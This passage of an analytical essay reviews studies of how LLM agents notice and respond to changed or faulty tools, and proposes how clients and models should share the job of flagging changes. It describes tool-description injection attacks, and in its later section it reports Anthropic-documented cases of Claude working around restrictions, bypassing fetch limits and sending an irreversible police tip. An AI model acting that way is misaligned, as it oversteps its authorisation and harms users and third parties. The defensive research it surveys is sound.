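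In a fifth of the trials, nothing interfered with the tools. In the rest, a layer of software between the agent and its tools was set to cause one of four faults once per trial. Some faults could occur only if the agent called a particular tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

| Fault | What the agent received | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error stating that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% |
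| "Schema drift" | An error stating that an argument was unknown | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | A normal-looking result with wrong content | 58.8% |
| None | The correct result of a successful call | 26.8% |

Overall, the agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials. In other trials, the software corrupted a result by moving a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents reported a problem with 58.8% of these results, but they also did so in more than a quarter of cases where the call had succeeded (last row of the table). Corrupting the result therefore raised the rate by 32 points.

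A language model judged whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. It was given the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human on 85.9% of the 92 trials both coded. The measure falls between noticing and flagging, because an agent that noticed a problem but didn't write about it counts as having missed it, while a remark in the agent's working text counts as a detection even if the final report to the user omits it.

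The name "schema drift" is misleading here because nobody quietly revised a definition. The tool rejected a call as if somebody had renamed an argument, and the agent learned of this from an error message. In the supplier example, the equivalent would be a server that renames `recipient` and rejects the old name, not one that adds `copy_to` or a sentence about bank details. The 91.2% shows that agents read error messages, which is useful but not surprising.

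Kraishan compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Only the Qwen result is solid, since the Claude result depends on the statistical model used and the DeepSeek result could be chance. Reasoning models might also notice a fault in their private reasoning without mentioning it in their reply, which could explain part of the gap.

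Telling the agent to be careful didn't help either. In further trials with the two Claude models, the prompt told the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, and chance could explain both increases. Detection of corrupted results fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. An early study of silent tool errors by Sun and colleagues in 2024 found that models often accepted wrong answers from a faulty calculator, but that a short disclaimer in the prompt improved detection. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because Sun and colleagues asked models to judge a single output, while the Claude agents had to spot the anomaly in the middle of other work.

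In the same trials, success scores were a poor indicator of whether agents noticed a problem. A trial counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents that treated the result as a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, and the others in 55.7%. This comparison mixes different faults. When the fault is held constant, noticing is associated with somewhat better odds of recovery, partly because of differences between the models.

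Silent corruption hardly affected recovery. Trials with a corrupted value recovered 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, because models vary from run to run. Corruption had little effect because a wrong value that the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but not what it does to the environment. For example, an agent that looked up a false balance and reported it would have passed.

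### How often a reported problem would be real

The 26.8% matters a great deal if a client is to act on an agent's reports. Suppose one call in 1,000 returns a wrong value and the other 999 return correct ones. The share of the agent's reports that concern a wrong value is then

(0.001 × 0.588) / (0.001 × 0.588 + 0.999 × 0.268) ≈ 0.22%

Of 100,000 calls, 100 would return wrong values, and the agent would report about 59 of them. It would also report a problem with about 26,800 of the 99,900 correct results, so only about one report in 460 would be right. In the supplier task, the agent would raise about eleven false alarms over 40 balance lookups even if every result were correct.

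The figure of one in 1,000 is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. If one call in ten returned a wrong value, about 20% of the reports would be right. The calculation also assumes that the rates from 24 simulated tasks hold elsewhere, that explicit errors are handled separately, and that every report about a successful call is a false alarm, though some may have concerned a real difficulty elsewhere in the task. The uncertainty in the two measured rates matters less. At one wrong value in 1,000 calls, their 95% confidence intervals put the share of correct reports between about 0.13% and 0.4%. A balance a hundred times too large is presumably easier to notice than one 40% too large.

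In the example, wrong values are isolated accidents, but a tool that has changed usually stays changed. If `get_balance` returned cents for all 23 remaining suppliers, we would expect about 14 reports at these rates, compared with six if nothing had changed. A supervising program that counted reports could detect the difference, even though any single report would be weak evidence. This works only if the agent judges each result more or less independently, because an agent that accepted the first figure in cents might well accept the rest.

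If one value in 1,000 is wrong, an agent with the same detection rate could raise a false alarm on only about one correct result in 1,700 for half of its reports to be correct. The models in this experiment raised false alarms far more often.

### Adapting to a change without remarking on it

Agents are much better at coping with harmless changes to a definition. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, altered tool definitions in three ways that left the tools themselves alone. They added outdated examples to descriptions, renamed arguments, and put extra tools with similar descriptions on the list. On 300 requests taken from conversations, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B lost the following accuracy:

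| Change to the definitions | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 1.3 points |
| Renamed arguments | 0.7 points |
| One extra, similar tool | 4.7 points |
| All three | 5.0 points |

Edited descriptions and renamed arguments caused losses about as small as the variation between runs on the original definitions. On a harder set of changes, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. The extra tool caused most of the drop because the model sometimes had trouble choosing between tools.

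The model answered each request once with the old definitions and once, separately, with the new ones. It never saw both together, so it had no change to notice. It only had to follow the current definition, which is also why a model can easily adapt without mentioning a change. If the server renamed `recipient` to `email`, a model that received the new schema would fill in `email`. Mentioning the new name would take extra effort, and a score for correct calls doesn't measure that.

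Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a program that checks each call against the current schema and asks the model to repair invalid ones. This raised accuracy under the combined changes from 71.7% to 81.3%. They warn that the same repairs could hide an attack that adds a malicious tool to the list. A client that uses such a program should therefore log the repairs.

Adapting is harder when a tool's behaviour changes and its definition doesn't reflect the change. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 functions with meaningless names such as `fn_d588`, so the agents had to try each one to learn what it did. Each episode had five tasks, and in one version the software reassigned seven of the names between tasks. The list of names stayed the same, but calling a name that used to read files might now list users.

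The strongest models still completed most episodes with the reassignments. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 20 completed episodes to 18, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 both with and without the reassignments. But with them, Claude Sonnet 5's successful episodes took 194 actions on average instead of 116, and it called outdated names 2.3 times per task.

The extra actions suggest that the agents adapted without diagnosing what had happened. The seven names traded functions in a ring, so an agent could follow a trail. Say `fn_a` used to read files and now lists users. If the agent remembers that `fn_b` used to list users, then `fn_b` must now do something else, and the agent should try it next. Following the trail leads to the file reader after at most six extra calls. Each task needs four of the 28 functions, so the chance that at least one of them has moved, times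 six, gives the expected cost:

(1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four functions from n. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 24 calls per later task beyond the minimum, and Claude Sonnet 5 took about 32. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents used some of these calls to learn functions they had not yet tried. A better test is how often an agent tried the right name within three calls of learning that a name had changed, when it could have followed the trail. Gemini did so in 11.0% of these cases, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.1%, compared with 10.6% for random choice. More reasoning reduced wasted searches but did not lead either model to follow the trail.

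Weaker models sometimes noticed that a result was odd but explained it away. Qwen 3.6 27B had used one function to search files, and after the function's name was reassigned, calls to it returned empty lists. The model decided it must have the file name slightly wrong and kept calling the function with different patterns.

### Wrong adaptations after a known change

An agent can also adapt wrongly when it has a written account of the change. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs affected by a software update, along with the release notes. The 73 tasks covered updates to Python, Node.js and the SQLite database. Some changes caused an error, while others only altered a result. In one task, Python's `sum()` became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

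In one part of the study, the models rewrote whole programs. The researchers took the incorrect programs that ran without error on a typical input and applied two checks to them. One check used only typical inputs, and the other added one input chosen from the release note to exercise the change.

| Model | Wrong programs that passed with typical inputs | With one input from the release note |
|---|---|---|
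| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch. The release note had already described the change, so these figures measure the checks, not whether the models noticed the change by themselves. They do show that an agent that adapts to a change and then tests an ordinary case may wrongly conclude that its program works.

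The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-luna to write test inputs from the release notes and to mark any for which the old output was no longer required. It marked 35 of 176, and these tended to be the inputs that would have exposed the change. When the researchers left out the marked inputs, the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%, measured over every repair that could be assembled from ready-made code fragments. Even with the release notes, the model misjudged which behaviour had to stay the same.

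### Unexpected information that agents ignore

A new tool or a new sentence in a description is information the agent did not ask for. In April, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents treat such information in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They left the complete solution to a task where the agent would come across it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as sending messages, they added a command to the tool's help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". On two benchmarks of computer work, they put the solution in a file in the agent's working directory.

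| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | over 90% of runs | at most 6.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A. Renaming the file made little difference. When the file was named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`, gpt-oss-120b opened or used it in 7% of runs on SWE-Bench.

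An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap or a way of cheating. To check this, Engländer and colleagues used a language model to review what agents wrote after seeing the solution and not using it. They found no case in which an agent was suspicious, and few in which an agent preferred its own approach. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 did not mention the command in 99.6% of these cases, and gpt-oss-120b did not in 78.3%. In most of the rest, the agent only listed "solution" among the available commands.

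The command had been in the help text from the start, so this did not test whether agents notice changes. The test was easier in one respect because the text was prominent and useful. If an agent overlooks a command that would finish its job, it seems unlikely to mention an optional `copy_to` that it doesn't need. However, an agent may give more attention to a tool definition in its prompt than to a line in a long help text.

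Two results suggest that models can do better when they reason at length or are prompted to reflect. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs when it reasoned at length, compared with 11% when it reasoned briefly. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, but that experiment compared different models or modes, while this one varied the effort of a single model. Using a helpful file is also different from doubting a result. A prompt to reflect, inserted when the agent first saw the file, raised the rate from 37% to 53%. The general instruction to check every result had no such effect in the fault experiment, so the timing of a reminder may matter.

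### Agents that know a change is coming

The agents in these experiments might have done better if told to look for a change. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were told to look for one, using 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells move and react according to hidden rules. The agent first explored a world freely. It then entered a version in which one rule would change at some point, and had to name the step at which it changed. An answer after the correct step earned partial credit, and an answer before it earned none.

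| Model | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best at planning but not at detecting changes. Across the six models, planning scores closely matched the pattern of scores on a well-known coding benchmark, while change detection scores were only weakly related to them. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are no reason to assume that a model that is better at coding is also better at detecting changes.

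People did better than the five models in the main comparison, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6. The human score overstates typical performance, because for each problem the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 attempts to represent an engaged person. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions, which shows the effect of a single difference. The models rarely did this. An agent with a changed tool could similarly repeat a harmless call whose earlier answer it still has, as ProbeID does.

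Grid worlds are very different from tool definitions, and a low score may reflect poor timing or a poor grasp of the original rules as well as a failure to notice the change. However, these agents knew that a change was coming, unlike an agent sending notices to suppliers.

### Which models, and which experiment is missing

The experiments differ in how recent their models are and in what the researchers recorded:

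| Study | Newest models | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whether the agent's text treated a result as a problem |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | Whether the call was correct |
| Engländer and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | Whether the agent used or mentioned the information |
| Toh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tasks completed and calls made |
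| Warrier and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | The step at which the agent placed the change |
| Chen and colleagues, on software updates | GPT-5.6-luna | Whether wrong repairs passed a check |

The fault experiment used models that are small or old by current standards, so its rates may not hold for the best current models. Models have clearly become better at adapting to changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 35% of the ScrambleToolBench episodes with reassigned names, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them. There is less reason to be optimistic that models will notice changes, since newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 still often adopted false results in the tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues.

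None of these six studies changed a tool's description or schema partway through a task and recorded whether the agent told the user. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could run the supplier task and replace the definition of `send_notice` after the 17th notice. Some runs would reword the description, and others would add `copy_to` or a request for bank details. In other runs, the client would reload the same definition, to show how often agents report changes that have not happened. Each version would need to run both with and without the old definition in the conversation, because a model cannot compare the new text with one that the client has removed. The researchers would record separately whether the remaining notices were right and whether the agent's message to the user mentioned the change.

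## What an agent should do when a tool changes

Suppose the client has found that `send_notice` changed after the 17th notice, or the agent has spotted an odd balance by itself. Somebody now has to decide whether the 18th notice goes out. In most current clients nobody does, because the client passes the new definition on and the model adapts to it. The case for having the agent react rests on four premises:

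1. The user approved the tool as it was, not as it is now.
2. The change may alter what a call does.
3. The agent knows the task, so it can judge whether the change matters.
4. Flagging a change costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four hold, an agent that learns of a change should at least tell somebody, and sometimes wait for an answer. Some of the four are less certain than others.

### How well the premises hold

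The user's task is a safer basis than their approval of the tool for judging what an agent may do after the tool changes. A publisher could fairly argue that approval covers ordinary maintenance, such as a reworded description or a bug fix, because people who install software expect updates. It's hard to extend that approval to `copy_to`, which lets the agent send a supplier's balance to a third party. Many clients also have no approval step, so their users never approved any version of the tool, but they still gave the agent an instruction. "Notify 40 suppliers of their balances" authorises 40 notices about balances but not sending bank details, whatever the user approved at installation.

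A change to a tool's definition may alter what a call does, but that possibility alone is a weak reason to flag the change. A server can change its behaviour without editing the definition, so any call may do something new. An edit makes this more likely, and how much more depends on what the edit says. If the possibility were reason enough, an agent would have to flag even a punctuation fix. The argument for flagging a change holds only if the change could affect the remaining calls in a way this user would mind.

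That judgement depends on the task, which the agent knows. Its context contains the user's instruction, the 17 notices and the balances behind them. A hash includes none of this. But the evidence on how well agents judge is discouraging. In the fault experiment, they missed about two in five corrupted results and objected to about a quarter of the sound ones. The result is a little less damning because Kraishan's system prompt told the agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which comes close to asking for silent adaptation. A developer who wants an agent to finish its jobs might well write the same line.

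The burden of flagging a change depends on how the agent does it. A line in the final report takes the user a few seconds to read. A question that halts the run is far more disruptive, and whether it is worth asking depends partly on how that disruption compares with the harm it could prevent.

### The case for leaving the job to software

Software compares definitions faster and more reliably than a model does. The SchemaCaps rule of Ameur and colleagues takes a median of 22 milliseconds, and at worst 10.5 seconds, to evaluate a changed schema, and a hash comparison takes far less. A hash comparison also gives the same result every time, and no wording in a description can make it miss a change. A model would take longer, cost more and sometimes miss the difference, so software seems clearly the better choice for detecting changes.

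Comparing a tool's schemas before and after a change only partly settles what the agent should do next. On artificial schemas, SchemaCaps prompted the user about 123 of 270 changes that gave the agent no new authority. That 46% depends on the mix of changes the researchers generated, so the rate on real servers could be much lower or higher. Still, a schema comparison ignores descriptions and cannot clear some harmless changes. Clearing those requires knowing what the user is trying to do.

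A second objection is that the model may never see the old version of the tool, because the client may have replaced it in the prompt. This is right, so a developer can't solve the problem by adding "report any changes to your tools" to the prompt. The client has to tell the model about the change first. The agent is only responsible for reacting to changes that the client reports or that show up in a tool's results.

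Most changes are harmless, and reporting every one would waste the user's time. Each needless report also makes the user less likely to read the next, so reporting everything could leave the user worse protected than reporting nothing. Something similar happened with SSH's warning about changed keys. The agent could flag only the changes that matter to the task, but it may misjudge which ones do. It can still record changes that look harmless in a log or final report, without interrupting the user.

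The hardest objection is that the party under suspicion writes the explanation for the change. A server that adds `copy_to` can also add a sentence saying that new audit rules require a copy of each notice to be sent to a certain address. The agent can't check this, so a model asked whether the change is legitimate has to rely on the server's own explanation. In the WebMCP experiments, agents often called an attacker's tool just because its description presented it as a required step.

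The model should ask whether the task needs the change, which it can answer from the user's instruction alone. For example, telling 40 suppliers their balances doesn't require sending anyone else a copy. If an audit rule does require one, the user can find out and say so.

This reply is incomplete because the model still has to read the hostile text, which may sway its answer to any question. A client can limit the damage by letting the model add objections but not remove them. For example, if the client holds `send_notice` because its schema widened, the model can recommend stopping altogether but cannot release the tool. Even if a hostile description sways the model, the outcome is then no worse than if the client had decided without the model.

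The drawback is that the model can no longer reduce the number of questions. A developer who wants fewer questions has to let the model dismiss some changes, and an attacker can then benefit from fooling it. This is sensible only if the agent can do nothing but look things up in public sources. The limit has to cover the whole agent, not just the changed tool, because instructions in one tool's description can affect how the agent uses another, as they did when a tool for adding numbers redirected email.

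### Dividing the work

Taken together, the objections and replies suggest that the client should detect the change and the model should judge its relevance. For `copy_to`, the work would go as follows:

1. The client compares the new definition with the approved copy, finds a widening and holds the tool.
2. It informs the model in its own words that `send_notice` has changed and is on hold.
3. The model works out which remaining calls the change affects, what else it can do in the meantime, and whether the task needs the new argument.
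4. The model puts a question to the user, and the client displays the old and new definitions beside it.
5. The user decides. The client enforces the decision, and nothing the model writes can alter it.

In the second step, even an argument's name is text that the server chose, so an attacker could choose one that reads like a command. The client can reduce this risk by reporting only "one new optional text argument" to the model and showing the name only to the user.

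The proxy that Ameur and colleagues built already does most of the client's share of the work. It also returns a reason when it rejects a call, so the model can tell the user why the tool is unavailable.

The researchers also staged an attack in which a reporting tool gained new destinations after approval, while a message in the agent's inbox contained instructions to forward reports to an outside address. A script stood in for the language model and followed the instructions every time. SchemaCaps still blocked the call, so its protection didn't depend on the model's judgement, although a live model might have caused harm in other ways.

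When a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't, as with the switch to cents, the client's comparison finds nothing, and the model is the first to encounter the figure of 125000. The client then needs a way to receive the model's report and act on it, for instance by holding `send_notice` until somebody has checked the balance.

### Six possible responses

Between carrying on and giving up there are several options, and they carry different risks:

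| Response | What happens to the next call | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It goes out as before, and the client logs the change | Nobody notices a harmful change |
| Adapt and flag | It goes out in a new form, and the agent tells the user | The adaptation is wrong and the user reads about it too late |
| Keep the old definition | The model works from the approved text, and the client refuses calls outside it | The server no longer behaves as the text describes |
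| Suspend the tool | The client refuses it, while the agent does other work | The agent looks for another route |
| Ask | It waits for the user's answer | Delay, or an approval that nobody has thought about |
| Stop | The agent makes no more calls and reports where it got to | The job remains unfinished |

Suspending a tool can make it harder for an agent to recover. In Kraishan's experiment, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9% of trials from a baseline of 63.3% in fault-free runs. Some agents also got stuck, responding to a fault by calling one tool at least three times in a row, usually with different arguments. This happened in as many as 22.2% of trials. A client that suspends a tool should therefore tell the agent that trying again won't help.

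For the five versions of the supplier example, these responses seem reasonable:

| Change after the 17th notice | Response before the 18th |
|---|---|
| Reworded description | Continue |
| `text` limited to 500 characters | Send the notices that fit and flag the limit, ask about the longer ones |
| New optional `copy_to` | Keep the old definition and mention the change in the final report |
| Description requests bank details | Suspend `send_notice` and ask |
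| Balances returned in cents | Hold the notices, check the earlier balances, then ask |

The agent should ask the user how to handle notices that exceed the 500-character limit. If the agent shortens a notice, it chooses what to leave out, and the paragraph on disputing the balance may matter more to the user than anything else in it. Splitting the notice in two keeps the content but sends the supplier two messages. Either might be fine, and one answer from the user would cover all the long notices.

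For `copy_to`, keeping the old definition is nearly as effective as a suspension and avoids the delay. The model has no reason to use an argument missing from its tool definition, and the client refuses any call that contains it. If the client can't refuse such calls, it should ask instead. The server could still secretly copy the notices to someone, but it could have done that before the change too.

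The request for bank details is evidence about whoever controls the server, and that server receives the text of every notice. This is a reason for the agent to check with the user before sending the remaining notices, even though the calls would still work without the bank details. The request may be innocent. The agent can't find that out, but the user probably can with one telephone call.

To check for the switch to cents, the agent can repeat its lookups for the 17 suppliers whose balances it already has, since a lookup doesn't change any data. This is a better check than judging from one strange number. If every figure is now exactly 100 times the earlier one, the unit has almost certainly changed. Dividing the remaining balances by 100 would usually be right, but if the operator is replacing copies of the server one at a time, some lookups may still reach an old copy. The agent would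 then turn a correct €1,250 into €12.50, and it would have no earlier figure for that supplier to compare against. It should hold the notices until the user or the operator confirms the unit, or until it has another source for the balances.

### The notices already sent

A change that the agent discovers before sending the 18th notice may have taken effect earlier. The server might have enforced its 500-character limit for an hour before declaring it, so some of the first 17 suppliers may have received truncated notices. A correction to a tool likewise casts doubt on everything the agent did before it. The agent's report should therefore list which notices it sent, when, and under which definition. The client can make this easier by logging a hash of the definition it is using with every call. In the earlier example with a five-minute time-to-live, the log would show that the client sent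 notices 18 to 29 under the old definition while the server was already running the new one.

An agent that finds mistakes among the 17 messages should not send corrections without asking the user. Each correction would go to the same supplier through the same suspect tool, and a second wrong figure would be worse than the first. The agent can draft the corrections and let the user decide whether to send them. Even if all 17 messages are right, the user may want to know that 17 suppliers have the full text and 23 will get a shorter one.

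The order of the work matters because an agent can't recall a notice after a supplier has read it. An agent that looks up one balance and sends one notice, 40 times over, mixes harmless calls with permanent ones. It could instead look up all 40 balances, draft all the notices, have the client fetch the tool definitions again, and only then start sending. If the tool switched to cents during the lookups, a group of balances would be far larger than the others, and the agent could catch the change before any supplier received a notice. The drawback is that the first balances would be slightly older when the notices go out.

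### When asking is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *L* the loss if the agent carries on and the change is harmful, *r* the chance that the user catches the harm when asked, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the agent carries on, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the user sometimes approves a harmful change. Asking is the cheaper choice when

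*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Take some invented numbers. One change in 1,000 is harmful (*p* = 0.001), the loss would be $10,000, and a question costs $2 of somebody's time. The expected loss without asking is $10. If the user catches half of the harmful changes (*r* = 0.5), a question prevents $5 of loss on average and is worth its $2. At *r* = 0.1 it prevents only $1, so it is not. The break-even point is

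*r* = *c* / (*pL*) = 2 / 10 = 0.2

If the same tool changes in the same way early or late in a session, only the user's attention differs. Testers in Anthropic's coding study refused an obviously dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% later on. If users did no better with changed tools, asking them about the change wouldn't be worthwhile at any point in the session.

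The formula leaves out users who refuse a harmless change. If that happens with probability *f* and costs *D*, the condition becomes

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

With *f* = 0.05 and *D* = $40, the right-hand side rises from $2 to about $4, and the user has to catch 40% of harmful changes instead of 20%.

A model's judgement enters through *p*. Suppose it reviews each change first, and picks out 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 changes, one of them harmful, the two policies compare as follows:

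| Policy | Questions | Cost of asking | Loss prevented at r = 0.5 | Loss prevented at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Ask about those the model picks out | about 51 | about $102 | $4,500 | $900 |

About 1.8% of the changes the model picks out are harmful, so asking the user about them is worth $2 a question even if the user catches only one harmful change in ten. The other changes have an expected loss of about $1.05 each, which would not justify a $2 question even to a user who never made mistakes. This is the best argument for giving the model a part in the decision, but it fails if an attacker can write text that the model accepts. In one earlier test, the best detector caught only 6.36% of descriptions that researchers had optimised to deceive agents. At that rate, with everything else the same, the model's review would prevent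 about $318 of loss at *r* = 0.5, and asking about every change would be a much better policy.

Timing matters too, because *L* covers only the loss an answer can still prevent. If the $10,000 is spread evenly over the 23 remaining notices and the agent asks before the 30th notice, an answer can affect only eleven notices and prevent about $4,780 of the loss. At *r* = 0.5, the question is then worth $2.39 instead of $5.

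Nobody knows *p* precisely, so an agent that calculated it for each change would still be guessing. The rule is more useful to a developer choosing defaults, since it shows which quantities matter and in which direction. But much of the loss may fall on the suppliers, whom nobody asks, so *L* has to include their losses as well as the user's. The rule also treats consent only as a way to prevent loss. A supplier whose bank details the agent sent without permission has a fair complaint even if no loss follows, which is a reason to ask about some changes regardless of the calculation.

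### Runs with no person present

If the agent sends its notices at two in the morning, asking means waiting until somebody wakes up. Suppose the delay costs $30. For an unremarkable change, with *p* = 0.001, asking is worth at most $10, even with a perfectly attentive user, so the agent should not delay the job to ask. For the request for bank details, *p* might be 0.2, and at *r* = 0.5 asking is worth $1,000, so the agent should wait, even if the notices go out a day late.

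Users can also answer some of these questions before they go to bed. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users give them goals and define in advance what they may do on their own. A separate check runs before an agent acts. For the supplier task, a user could let the agent keep sending notices if the only change to `send_notice` is a new optional argument that the agent leaves empty, and require it to hold the notices after any other change. Without such a rule, a cautious default is to finish the lookups and drafts, make no permanent changes through the altered tool, and leave a message for the morning.

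Under SchemaCaps, an agent can resume using a suspended tool if a later release gives the agent no more authority than the approved schema did. For example, if the operator withdraws `copy_to` at three in the morning, the agent can resume without waking anybody. It would be unwise to resume automatically if the request for bank details were withdrawn an hour later, because this could mean either that the operator had removed an intruder or that the intruder had collected enough details.

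### What OpenAI's published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers and users, while messages from tools have "No Authority". If a balance lookup returns a sentence asking for bank details, the model should treat it as information and not obey it.

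A changed tool description is harder to handle. In the same document, the model receives the list of tools and their documentation in a system or developer message. Plain text in such a message counts as an instruction at that level unless it is quoted or marked as untrusted. The model could therefore mistake a third party's new sentence about bank details for an instruction from the developer. Because the sentence came later, it might even override an earlier instruction at the same level. Under the document's rules, a model should disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake or that conflicts with the intent behind a higher-level one. But a developer who inserts third-party descriptions would do better to mark them as untrusted than to rely on the model to recognize such instructions.

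That version dates from October 2025. OpenAI has revised the document since, including on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. A tool changing halfway through a task is one such situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions basically unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

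OpenAI's Model Spec gives agents reasons both to work around unexpected obstacles and to be cautious about doing so. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A model that supplies a renamed argument is filling in a detail. It is less clear whether a model that supplies an address for `copy_to` is too. The 2025 version of the Spec requires extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and its first example is sending an email. It also says that a model that cannot carry out an instruction should say so and continue with the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. An agent whose `send_notice` is on hold would therefore report that it sent 17 notices and that 23 remain unsent.

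The new version adds rules that closely fit the case of a suspended tool. According to Mowshowitz, the model should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed, and should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

By contrast, a user can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which used to be at the highest level, where nobody could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. It seems defensible for changed tools, because a user who finds the reports useless should be able to switch them off, though the suppliers have no say in it.

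None of these rules settles when an agent should stop because a tool has changed. The 2025 version makes inaction the default only when two of the highest-level rules conflict, and a new optional argument is unlikely to cause such a conflict. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Learning to refuse a blatant request for passwords may not teach a model how to handle `copy_to`.

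### When agents work around a restriction

A suspended tool protects the user only if the agent accepts the suspension. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, gives reason for doubt. It groups the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
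- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a fetch tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

The detailed cases arose during ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic classes most of them as "persistence", meaning that when the model could not finish the task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This pattern matters more for changed tools than any single incident, because putting a tool on hold also prevents an agent from finishing its task as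 given. An agent with 23 notices left to send and access to a command line could send them from there, so that all 40 suppliers received one. It might regard this as a sensible adaptation.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes an action that an agent cannot easily take back. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, with the words "I may have information regarding this case". It left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not write back to ask whether the tip was genuine.

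These cases show that a current developer's models sometimes treat a barrier as a problem to solve. They don't involve a tool that changed during a task, and a collection of incidents cannot show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also points out that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it relies on several layers of protection, including training and automated classifiers.

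Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic's immediate response was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations. On a smaller scale, a client that suspends `send_notice` should also block the agent's other ways of sending mail and give the agent an easy way to report that the job is unfinished.

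## Training a model to flag changes

An easy way to report unfinished work helps only if the agent uses it, and ordinary training does little to encourage that. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For the supplier task, the obvious score is 1 if all 40 suppliers receive the right notice and 0 otherwise. Mentioning the new `copy_to` argument doesn't raise the agent's score, and stopping to ask about it results in a 0 unless the training environment includes somebody who answers.

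GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that of 16 attempts, eight finish silently, four finish and mention the change, and four stop to ask. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the training signals are

finished: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58

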